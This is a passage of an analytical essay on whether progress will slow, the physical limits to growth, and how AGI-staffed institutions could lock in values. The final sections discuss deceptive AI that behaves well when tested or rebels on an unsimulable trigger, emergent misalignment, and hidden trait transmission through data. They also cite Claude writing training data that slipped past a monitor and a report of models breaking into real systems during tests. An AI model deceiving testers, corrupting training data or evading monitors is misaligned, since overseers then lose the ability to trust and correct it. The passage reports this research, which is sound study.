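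This argument applies only to human history, because the Cambrian explosion did not involve invention. It also assumes that people will continue to do the inventing. The feedback broke because richer societies had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more people. If machines can do research, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, better technology could again increase the number of researchers, without anyone having more children. Korotayev's proportionality would then point to renewed acceleration. His inference from population to a long slowdown holds only if AI does not replace human researchers on a large scale, which is the point in dispute.

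### Acceleration, slowdown or another wave

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue through the singularity, which he dates to 2045 in his book. The historian Akop Nazaretyan expected a change around the middle of the century deeper than the agricultural or industrial revolutions. He and Panov thought civilisation would survive it only if restraint kept pace with destructive power.

Korotayev sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by several orders of magnitude around 2029. He interprets the date as a sign of an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to deceleration, and he thinks the deceleration started decades earlier. He calculates that growth in world population and output began to leave its accelerating path around 1973, and he cites studies that report slower innovation in recent decades. Modis believes change was fastest around 2000. Panov later studied the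 slowdown of science, and he expects science to lose its leading role as its methods are exhausted. David LePoire, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, uses an S-shaped learning curve, on which only half of all discoveries have been made by the inflection point. He counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation), so the curve would imply three more.

If the slowdown mirrored the acceleration, the intervals between great changes would double where they used to halve. A thousand years after the turning point, the next great change would be another thousand years away, and after a million years it would be a million years away. Development would never end, but the periods without fundamental change would grow without limit. To the people living in it, such a civilisation would look more and more settled, even if nobody had tried to lock in its values or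 institutions. The symmetry is only an assumption, however. We have seen at most the first few decades of the slowdown, and we cannot infer from them how it would continue over thousands of years.

Leonid Grinin and colleagues, in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, expect another burst of progress before the slowdown. They divide the past 40,000 years into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and the present "scientific-cybernetic" system. Each system has six phases, and they count the start of each phase as a turning point. The turning points observed so far fit a hyperbola that ends in 2018, close to the dates from the other lists.

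Grinin and colleagues then add turning points that have not happened yet. The first three systems lasted 30,000, 9,400 and 525 years, but their phases took up similar proportions of the total. The first phase always took between 28% and 33%. The researchers apply these proportions to the present system, which began in the 1950s, to predict new phases in about 2030 and 2055. They expect medicine for an ageing population to drive rapid progress from the 2030s, and older, more conservative societies to hold it back by the end of the century. Including the predicted phases moves the singularity to 2106. Korotayev, who worked on the study, gave that date a margin of 20 to 30 years in an interview, Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*. He expects significantly fewer discoveries in the 22nd century than in the 21st, and fewer still in the 23rd.

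A few predicted data points have moved the date by 88 years. They come from a theory of cycles with only three completed examples, and the authors drew the boundaries of every phase themselves. The year 2106 therefore depends mainly on that theory and only a little on the historical curve. Later events have also weakened some of the reasoning. In the 2020 interview, Korotayev doubted that the 2030s would accelerate more than the 1950s and 1960s had, partly because experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields of AI. Six years later, AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

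### Whether the milestones show anything

The main objection to the lists is that their authors chose the milestones with hindsight. People know recent history in more detail than the distant past, so a list of important events will cluster near the present even if important events have always been equally common. Korotayev and LePoire acknowledge in *The Singularity in Big History* that human perception might explain the trend, and that some contributors to their own book on the subject see no pattern.

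Much in Modis's list supports this objection. Eight of its 27 entries fall within the last 5,000 years, while a single entry, dated to 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, although Panov dates the Cambrian explosion alone to 590 to 510 million years ago. Later entries also focus more on our own relatives. The list includes the first orangutan, but no plants between the first flowering plants and the start of farming.

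The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks. In Modis's list, each interval uses up between 34% and 75% of the time remaining before the singularity. R² is still almost 1 because the rates span about eight powers of ten, so an error of a factor of two barely lowers it. Even if each interval used up a random share of the remaining time, between none and all of it, R² would typically be about 0.97. A high R² therefore shows that milestones become steadily sparser further back in time, which would also happen if we knew less about older events.

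The end date is even less certain. Moving it by 20 years makes no visible difference to the fit for an event a million years ago, so the date depends almost entirely on the entries since the Renaissance. Panov got 2004, plus or minus 15 years, from his own list, while Korotayev used a different method on the same list and got 2027. Korotayev attributes the close match between his date for Panov's list and the date for population growth largely to coincidence.

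Korotayev also has "lots of complaints" about how Panov and Modis described, selected and dated their milestones, and he took their work seriously only after his own analysis gave nearly the same curve for both lists. He answers the objection by arguing that the lists are independent. Modis consulted 11 sources, all in English, and Panov consulted 30, mostly by Russian scientists, with none in common. Panov's later English version added articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev worked from the Russian version.

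Modis and Panov worked from separate reading lists, which rules out copying, but they may still have shared a point of view. Both lived at the end of the twentieth century and relied on writers who knew more about recent periods, such as ancient Rome, than about remote ones, such as the Permian. Korotayev also stresses how little the two lists of events have in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten entries and Panov seven. He presents this as further proof of independence, but it also supports the critics. If two quite different selections of events produce the same curve, the curve may well come from something the selections share, such as the date from which both men were looking back. Earlier calculations offer one test of this. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams tried a similar calculation and got two dates, 1921 and 2025. The first was only twelve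 years ahead of him, as the critics would predict, but the second is close to the modern dates.

Hindsight cannot explain all of the apparent acceleration. Life consisted of simple cells for around two billion years, and stone tools changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, whereas electricity and computers spread around the world within a few generations. The population estimates also show strong acceleration, and they don't depend on a choice of milestones, though the early ones are rough. There is therefore good evidence that change has sped up over human history, but poor evidence for one exact law that covers four billion years and stops holding in the 2020s. A forecast of slowdown needs support from current trends in research and growth.

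## Whether discovery and growth would run out

The historical curves leave open whether development will slow down, but physical limits are a separate reason to expect that it will. People who appeal to these limits often fail to distinguish three possible endings. Growth in resources could stop, so that the economy used no more energy and materials each year than the year before. Technology could stop improving. Or knowledge and culture could stop changing. The first two could happen without the third. For example, the violin's design has changed little since the early nineteenth century, and the world could manage with the same number of violins forever, but composers would still write new music for them.

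Fast development reaches the limits on resources and technology much sooner, because the time left depends on how many doublings remain and how long each takes. Speed matters less for knowledge and culture, which may have no reachable limit.

### Resources

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, starts from economic growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in rich countries. At that rate the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

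1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 3.3 × 10^70 times its present size. By a generous estimate the Galaxy contains 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Farming is more than 8,200 years old, so growth at a rate that seems ordinary to us could not last as long as farming already has.

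The increase amounts to about 234 doublings, which would take 234 years at one doubling a year and less than 20 years at one a month.

Energy sets an earlier limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Collecting all of the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion. The table shows how long growth could continue if output per unit of energy stayed the same, with the atoms in the Galaxy for comparison.

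| Limit | Doublings | At 2% a year | One doubling a year | One doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power on Earth | 12 | 400 years | 12 years | 1 year |
| All of the Sun's output | 41 | 1,450 years | 41 years | 3½ years |
| One world economy per atom in the Galaxy | 232 | 8,100 years | 232 years | 19 years |

By a similar calculation on Do the Math, a blog hosted by the University of California, San Diego, energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's total output in 1,350 years. Growth might stop well before then, because according to the blog, even a shell of solar panels 4 mm thick, built around the Sun at Earth's distance, would need a whole Earth's worth of material. On Earth, growth is also constrained because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) examines this constraint.

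The bottom row of the table overstates how long fast growth could last, because most of the Galaxy would be out of reach. After 232 years, ships travelling at almost the speed of light could have visited only stars within 232 light years, and the Galaxy is about a hundred thousand light years across. Growth would not be exponential over longer periods either. If settlers spread in all directions through evenly scattered stars, the resources within their reach grow with the cube of time, t³, so the growth rate is 3/t. That is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Expansion could continue for billions of years, but the annual growth rate would soon be tiny.

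Economic value can grow without using more atoms, though, since a good song needs no more of them than a bad one. Karnofsky answers this objection in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagines that every atom in the Galaxy is a person who lives for a year, and that each second of each life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would pass that level in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky grants that this does not prove such growth impossible, but it shows how much someone has to believe to expect it. Exponential growth in resources will therefore almost certainly end, and exponential growth in value probably will too, although invention could continue after both.

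### The case for technological maturity

The Technological Completion Conjecture, which is Bostrom's reason for expecting maturity, relies on useful knowledge accumulating from one generation to the next. We can already identify some of the capabilities that continued research should eventually provide. The engineer Eric Drexler uses the term "theoretical applied science" for the use of simulation and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. Concluding from Bostrom's conjecture that improvement will end requires one more premise, that each capability has a best possible level of performance. Physics often sets such a limit. For example, a heat engine has a maximum efficiency, and no signal can travel faster than light.

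In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate the limits for computing, beginning with software. A human brain performs about 10^24 arithmetic operations in a lifetime of learning. They assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, software could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. They multiply this by a further factor of between 10^4 and 10^12 because they think software could surpass the brain's efficiency. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, can share what they know only through language, and have brains that evolution arrived at by blind search. Taking the middle of the range gives a total gain of about 10^13.

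For chips, Davidson and colleagues use Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information. One joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, three million times as many as current chips. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle do better. Finally, more chips could be built, and they think energy collected on Earth could power about 300,000 times as many as now. Together, the three sources allow AI's effective computing power to grow by a factor of about 10^24, or 10^33 with all of the Sun's energy.

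Fast progress could use up even these enormous margins within a lifetime. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's two scenarios, algorithms become either 2.5 or 5 times as efficient each year. A 10^13-fold gain would take 33 years at the slower rate and 19 at the faster. The 10^13 estimate of the limit could easily be wrong, since its range runs from 10^9 to 10^17. But because the gains compound, software would still reach its limit after 23 to 43 years at the slower rate. Davidson and colleagues add that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before then.

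Fields that have to wait for experiments would mature later than computing, and even then small improvements could continue. In the Econlib article *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer gives the example of coffee shops that redesigned their cups so that one size of lid fits them all. He thinks it takes millions of such discoveries to double a nation's average income. Bostrom's conjecture covers only important basic capabilities, so a mature civilisation could keep making such small improvements for a very long time. But it would no longer face inventions on the scale of the printing press or the atomic bomb, which matter far more to whether institutions can last.

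### Ideas that get harder to find

The growing effort needed for research might hold technology back long before physical limits do. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured research productivity, the rate of growth that a given number of researchers can achieve. This productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s in the American economy as a whole. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper found similar declines in research on crop yields, new drugs and heart disease.

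Falling research productivity does not show that a field is nearly exhausted. It fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips were also improving by 35% a year, and firms kept adding researchers because the results were so valuable. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of chip density raised the research effort needed to keep improving at the same rate by only about 15%, while each doubling of the overall level of technology in the economy raised it about tenfold.

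Some economists reject the diagnosis that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending are rising. Firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), such explanations have also drawn criticism. Patents also vary greatly in value, so a rising count could include many minor ideas. Under either explanation, economies have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate.

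Rising difficulty need not slow progress while research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. But effort cannot grow exponentially for ever, because researchers, human or artificial, need energy and materials. If effort stopped growing altogether, the idea-production equation would give

A(t) = A₀ (1 + β g₀ t)^(1/β),

where A₀ is the level of technology at that moment and g₀ its growth rate. Suppose this happened at the end of a compressed century, with technology growing by 12.5% a year, and that β is 2.4 as before. Technology would double in the next 14 years. The following doubling would take 75 years, the one after that 400, and the next 2,100. A million years of research would bring fewer than eight doublings, about as many as 42 years would have brought at the original pace.

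In this model, technology never reaches a final state, but it eventually changes so slowly that people would hardly notice any improvement in their lifetimes. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues therefore supports a long slowdown, but it does not show how close any technology is to its physical limit.

### A question closed for good

Some searches do end completely, and the search for faster matrix multiplication is a recent example. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly for graphics, AI and much else. The obvious way to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and further work had brought it down to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). It could not go below 2, because the answer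 alone contains n² numbers. Many researchers expected 2 to be the true value, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) still described it as the goal.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon reached the same bound by an independent construction, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4 and no future intelligence will lower it. Maier explains that any method for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications and divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

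The history also shows that the pace of progress is a poor indicator of a limit. The exponent stayed near 2.37 for decades, which could have suggested that no further progress was possible, yet there was still a substantial improvement to find. The experts who expected further progress were right that it would come but wrong about where it would stop, and only the proof of the lower bound established the limit.

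The result settled only the exponent. Maier notes that it won't change practical computing, where the size of the matrices and the design of the chips matter more. Mathematics as a whole cannot end in this way, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no workable list of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers. Closed questions are evidence that particular technologies and theories can reach a final form, but weak evidence that knowledge in general will.

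### The information crisis

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem expected science to run short of scientists. When he wrote *Summa Technologiae* in 1963, their number was doubling every 10 to 15 years, and he calculated that at that rate everyone on Earth would be a scientist within about half a century. He predicted that exponential growth would end between 1990 and 2030, and called the result an "information crisis".

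Panov takes up the idea and gives three causes. The most important is cost. Each new problem tends to be more complex and expensive than the last, and in 1993 the United States abandoned a giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider. Panov fears a vicious circle in which fewer discoveries reduce public interest, so governments cut funding and discoveries become rarer still. The second cause is ethical. A civilisation cautious enough to survive its own technology might forbid many experiments, as people now object to human cloning. Lastly, a field may have nothing important left to discover.

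Panov sees "no serious grounds" for thinking that science is exhausted. He worries more that people will believe it is, since that belief could also lead to cuts. His argument therefore concerns the institutions that fund and permit science, and budget cuts and bans can both be reversed. He suggests the study of messages from other civilisations as a possible successor to science. He thinks these messages would mostly concern art, history and other humanistic subjects, and might take many thousands of years to interpret. This would require other civilisations to exist and to send messages.

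Artificial researchers would remove the limit in Lem's calculation, and robots could reduce the cost of building large instruments. Ethical limits would remain, and a government determined to prevent dangerous inventions might tighten them. Those in power could then stop research before technology reached maturity, with a great deal still to discover.

### Endless combinations

Romer and others reply that ideas cannot run out, because new ones come from combining old ones. Romer's Econlib article uses chemistry as an example. There are about 100 elements, and he counts 94 million ways to choose four of them. With 3,500 possible sets of proportions for each choice, that makes some 330 billion recipes, which laboratories testing a thousand a day would need nearly a million years to get through. But Romer counts each recipe 24 times, once for each order of its four elements. The correct total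 is about 14 billion, which would take some 37,000 years to test. His conclusion still holds, because he also leaves out temperature, pressure and recipes with more than four elements.

A faster civilisation running a billion tests a day could get through 14 billion tests in two weeks. But it could not keep up as the number of ingredients rises, since each new ingredient doubles the number of possible combinations. With 232 ingredients, there are more combinations than atoms in the Galaxy. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn this abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

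Most combinations are worthless, however. When Romer presented his calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones (2022) tells this story in *Recipes and Economic Growth* and calculates how much the search for better recipes can achieve. If each recipe's quality is an independent random draw, then after K trials the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality.

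The size of the gains depends on how rare excellent recipes are. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are extremely rare, the best recipe improves in proportion to the logarithm of K. Going from a billion trials to 10^70 would make it only about eight times as good. Jones still gets exponential economic growth from this distribution by assuming that the number of ingredients grows exponentially and that researchers evaluate every combination. Physical limits rule that out in the long run, unless researchers can reject most combinations without testing them. If excellent recipes are less rare, the gains are larger. Jones's result on record-breaking also holds when quality has a fixed maximum, in which case new records would continue indefinitely but by ever smaller margins.

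Vast numbers of artificial researchers might also explore less than one would expect from their numbers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a 2025 comparison of leading models from four companies, whose errors in chemistry and physics had correlations above 0.8, apparently because the models had learned from the same texts. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but the range of topics has shrunk by 4.6%, according to research cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). But AI can also widen a search, as when the program AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of proteins that nobody had mapped and basic research on them increased. The model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* implies that moderately capable AI favours incremental research and that only highly capable AI encourages more novel work.

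The physicist David Deutsch defends endless discovery on other grounds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that every solution raises new problems, and that with the right knowledge people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid. Bostrom would agree with much of the second claim, which resembles his own conjecture, but the two differ on whether the list of important achievements is finite. Endless new problems would keep knowledge growing but would not raise the speed of light or the number of operations a chip can perform per joule.

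Combinations therefore give a strong reason to expect that knowledge and culture could keep changing, but only a weak one to expect technology to keep improving. Bostrom observes that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either settle into one of them or repeat itself. But even a simple system can take a long time to do so. Three hundred on-off switches have about 2 × 10^90 different settings, and going through them at a billion a second would take more than 10^73 years. A society can vary in far more than 300 ways, in its music, laws, religions and moral beliefs, and competition could continue to change it long after technology had stopped advancing. Even over trillions of years, those features would stay the same only if something actively preserved them or nothing disturbed them.

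## How AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make active preservation of this kind feasible. An institution could store a detailed record of its values without loss and staff itself with AI systems that acted on those values competently and faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Outside rivals might still destroy it, and even without rivals it would fail if it could not keep its own values.

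An institution with a constant 1-in-1,000 risk of losing its values each year would keep them for about 1,000 years on average. To have an even chance of keeping them for a million years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 7 in 10 million.

### Storing minds instead of texts

Writing let people pass on far more than memory could hold, but a text covers only the questions its writers thought of. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about embryo screening. If it becomes possible to copy a human brain into software, an institution could keep its founders' minds and question them about every new case. Otherwise, it could build AI minds that discuss borderline cases with the founders at length and use a huge archive about the founders to predict what they would have thought of later cases.

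This would allow an institution to preserve values that nobody could write down completely, such as reverence for a particular religion, or a commitment to do whatever a certain group of people would have wanted. It wouldn't work for every value, because some people object to lock-in itself, and some ways of making decisions cannot stay stable for long.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect purpose-built minds to preserve a set of values better than copies of people would. Humans want some things for themselves, so two copies of the same founder might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict. Human values also drift in ways that serve no purpose.

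### Copying without loss

Scribes who copied manuscripts made mistakes, and later scribes copied the mistakes along with the text. Computers can avoid this because digital data consist of bits, each either 0 or 1. A computer with several copies can compare them and correct any bit that differs from the majority before more errors build up.

Suppose that an institution wants to keep a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10^15 bits, for a billion years. It holds five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day. Suppose also that each copy has a 1.5 × 10^−11 chance of flipping on any given day, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory. The majority goes wrong only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance for each bit is about

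10 × (1.5 × 10^−11)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^−32 per day.

Multiplying by the number of bits and the 3.65 × 10^11 days in a billion years gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that even one bit is lost.

A fire or an earthquake can destroy all five copies at once, so the institution would also need archives in several distant places. If it had five archives, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being destroyed on any day but took only a day to replace, the chance of losing all five together in a billion years would be about 1 in 2,700. Keeping five copies in each archive takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a lot for all of a civilisation's data but very little for a few crucial minds. The scheme assumes that someone keeps supplying electricity and replacing old hardware.

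More efficient codes need less space than full copies. The Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven, whereas keeping three full copies would take eight extra bits. In 1948, Claude Shannon proved the noisy-channel theorem, which gives the limit on how efficient codes can be. Even if a tenth of all bits flipped at random, a code that stored a long enough message in about 1.9 times as many bits could make the chance of an uncorrected error as small as desired.

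An AI system also has to compute, and one faulty step can spoil all the later ones. Von Neumann worked on this problem in 1952. The simplest solution is to run each step on n machines and pass on the most common result. If the machines fail independently, the chance that the majority fails shrinks roughly as e^(−cn), where c is larger for more reliable machines. In a computation of w steps, the chance of any such failure is then at most about w e^(−cn). To keep it below some small number δ, the designers need

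n ≥ (ln w + ln(1/δ)) / c.

The number of machines per step therefore grows only with the logarithm of w, and the total work grows as w log w. If each machine got a tenth of its steps wrong, a computation a million times as long would need about 27 more machines per step. The machines that count the votes can fail too, but designers can arrange the computation so that these failures rarely affect the result.

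### Errors that all the copies share

The same calculation applies to judgements. Suppose an institution puts every difficult question to 101 copies of a judge and follows the majority. If each copy independently gets 10% of questions wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least 51 copies are, and the chance of this is about 10^−24. The institution could answer one question a day for a million years and almost certainly never make a mistake.

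However, copies of one mind do not make errors independently. Suppose that 1% of questions involve an argument that misleads every copy because of a flaw they all share with the original. The majority will then get at least 1% of questions wrong, or about 3.7 million over the same million years, however many copies vote. If all the errors came from shared flaws, 101 copies would be wrong as often as one.

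Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend majority votes among AI copies only to counter drift that is effectively random. They also suggest giving the copies different backgrounds and different summaries of the case, which would make some of their errors less correlated but would not fix a flaw copied from the original. Judges with different designs might help more, although today's leading models from different companies make many of the same scientific mistakes.

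Error correction preserves flaws along with everything else. Training an AI to be stable can have a similar effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models that were first trained on subtly risky financial advice and then trained to respond consistently. As the title indicates, the second stage can entrench the fault.

### Keeping the enforcers faithful

Today, an institution has to delegate its work to people, who also want other things, such as status and survival. If AGI did all the essential work, the institution could choose the motives of its workers, provided it had solved the alignment problem of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require aligned systems to be good at achieving the goal. The systems may still make mistakes, but only by accident, never as part of a plan to undermine the institution.

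They argue that lock-in needs only a relatively easy version of alignment. The AI can have roughly human ability, and it can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competing systems. The AI also need not share its founders' values exactly, since a ruler might prefer a machine with nearly the right values to a long line of human successors.

Even a well-aligned system's values might drift, because it has to learn about a changing world. If its goals were in a separate file, the institution could protect that file with error correction and let the rest of the system learn freely. But human values seem to be spread over many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences can change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore ask how an institution could stay stable if the values of its individual AI systems sometimes changed.

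The main proposed method for preserving values is to reset AI systems to an earlier state. When a new or especially important question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original judge, which would learn only what it needed to know for that case. Systems that did routine work could return to a well-tested state every day. Resetting is harder for research, because a researcher may need years of accumulated knowledge. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject would supervise such researchers and approve each new design. They might not follow every detail, but they could veto anything that looked catastrophic.

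One central group of judges could interpret the institution's values. Other systems would then need only the simpler goal of doing what the judges wanted, and would ask them when unsure. However, a colony 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer.

The institution would also keep testing its systems, for example by simulating crises to see whether they stayed loyal. A disloyal system might behave well whenever it suspected a test, but testers who are at least as clever as the system can spot and remove the same clues. Some situations are still impossible to simulate. For instance, a system might plan to rebel only when shown the factors of a certain enormous number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers couldn't find them to run the test. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising systems whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and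 using transparency tools to look for disloyal intentions in their internal computations.

Simulations can also cause trouble when AI systems too readily assume they are in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An institution that constantly tested its enforcers might similarly teach them to treat a real crisis as another exercise.

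### An AI-enforced constitution

MacAskill gives an example of how these methods could work together. A dominant power, such as a country, a company or a world government, wants to make a constitution permanent. It takes four steps:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or all military and police robots might have designs that make them obey the constitution, prevent violations and refer disputes to the AGI.
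3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI to check that working systems have kept their goals as they learn.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Suppose the constitution requires an election every four years, and a president tries to cancel one. In a human state, the outcome would depend on whether soldiers and officials went along. In MacAskill's example, the robots would refuse and would also stop the president from building others that obeyed. But the arrangement depends heavily on the first step, because an AGI that misunderstood the constitution would enforce its misunderstanding just as reliably.

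Two rival countries could make a treaty binding in the same way, which would spare both the damage of conflict. Each would have to verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to interpret an AGI's weights well enough, which they cannot yet do.

A government would not need all of this technology at the start. If its leaders could make it very likely that they would stay in power for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods would add up to more than a million years. Each period would have to make the next one safer as well as longer, because a 95% chance of surviving each period would give only a 42% chance of surviving all 17. If the risk started at 5% and halved each time, the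 overall chance would be about 90%, and further periods would hardly reduce it.

### New cases and dangerous arguments

An unchanging constitution will eventually meet cases its founders never imagined. Suppose it gives every citizen one vote, and a citizen who exists as software makes a million copies of himself the day before an election. The founders may have had no opinion on whether each copy should vote. A stored judge would still give an answer, but that answer might depend on how someone described the problem.

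The institution then needs to tell value drift from a sensible response to new information. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs of drift:

- A judge's conclusion plainly contradicts values that the original stated clearly.
- A less-informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of the judge's reasoning, is confident that the judge has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- Copies reach different conclusions when they hear the same arguments in a different order.

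None of these signs is conclusive. Even a good decision can sound terrible in a summary that leaves out a crucial fact, so the less-informed copy should object only when it is very sure. If the order of the arguments changes the answer, the original values may never have determined one. The institution could still make the law stable by choosing an answer and enforcing it for ever, but the founders would not have settled the question. If lock-in is defined by uncertainty, that part of the future would become locked in only when the judges ruled.

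New technology can also bring values into conflict. An institution might want to keep its power, obey the population and avoid influencing people's beliefs. If an invention made the population want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these aims.

A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid many such problems by limiting what its systems think about. When a question repeatedly made the judges disagree or seem corrupted, the institution could settle for an imperfect but safe decision. It could use simple AI systems to recognise the argument that caused the trouble and keep it away from everyone else. At the extreme, it would stop all philosophical inquiry, and so preserve even values that careful thought would show to be incoherent.

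But a simple system may fail to recognise a dangerous argument in an unfamiliar form. It is also hard to ban philosophy without banning invention, because new technology can raise philosophical questions, such as how many votes a citizen who has been copied should have. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that an institution might have to halt technological and social change as well. It could then survive on Earth for a very long time, but if it halted technology too early, it could not leave before the expanding Sun made the planet uninhabitable in a few billion years.

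They also note a possible exception to their claim. If moral truths exist and careful thinkers tend to find them, every institution that kept doing philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way. Many different sets of values could then last only in institutions that refused to think about some questions.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky describes another extreme arrangement, in which digital people would live in virtual environments that reset whenever anything important changed. He finds this frightening, and says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in. The designers would have to decide in advance which changes counted as important, so automatic resets would still require interpretation.

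### How stable current models' values are

Training a language model today adjusts one large set of weights, which holds both what the model knows and how it tends to behave, so its values are not stored separately. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. For example, it gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

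*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) found the same effect under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the effect in terms of "personas", the types of character that a model picks up from its training text. Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can strengthen a persona that behaves badly in other ways too.

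*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict this effect when asked in advance. General misalignment fits the training data more efficiently than misbehaviour in one area, and it better withstands small disturbances to the model. But adding a penalty to the training kept the change narrow. Knowledge and values are therefore entangled in these models, but training can still change one without the other.

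To prevent drift, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest showing important new information to a few copies of an AI and testing them before the rest see it. More recent experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) show how such a test could mislead. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and training on them alone had no effect. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt included a particular name. In another experiment, adding harmless examples to flawed ones raised the rate of misaligned answers from 7% to 16% under one type of instruction, but left it unchanged under ordinary instructions.

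The same data can therefore be harmless to one copy but change the behaviour of another that has learned different things. An institution would have to test combinations of information, but there would be far too many to test them all.

A screen for dangerous material might also fail against a persistent opponent. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had Claude write training examples meant to corrupt a small experimental model's values without alerting a monitor. Claude could practise against the monitor, and succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, and the monitor resembled only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. An institution could try to prevent such practice by keeping its screens secret, but over a million years it would have to keep them secret from a great many people.

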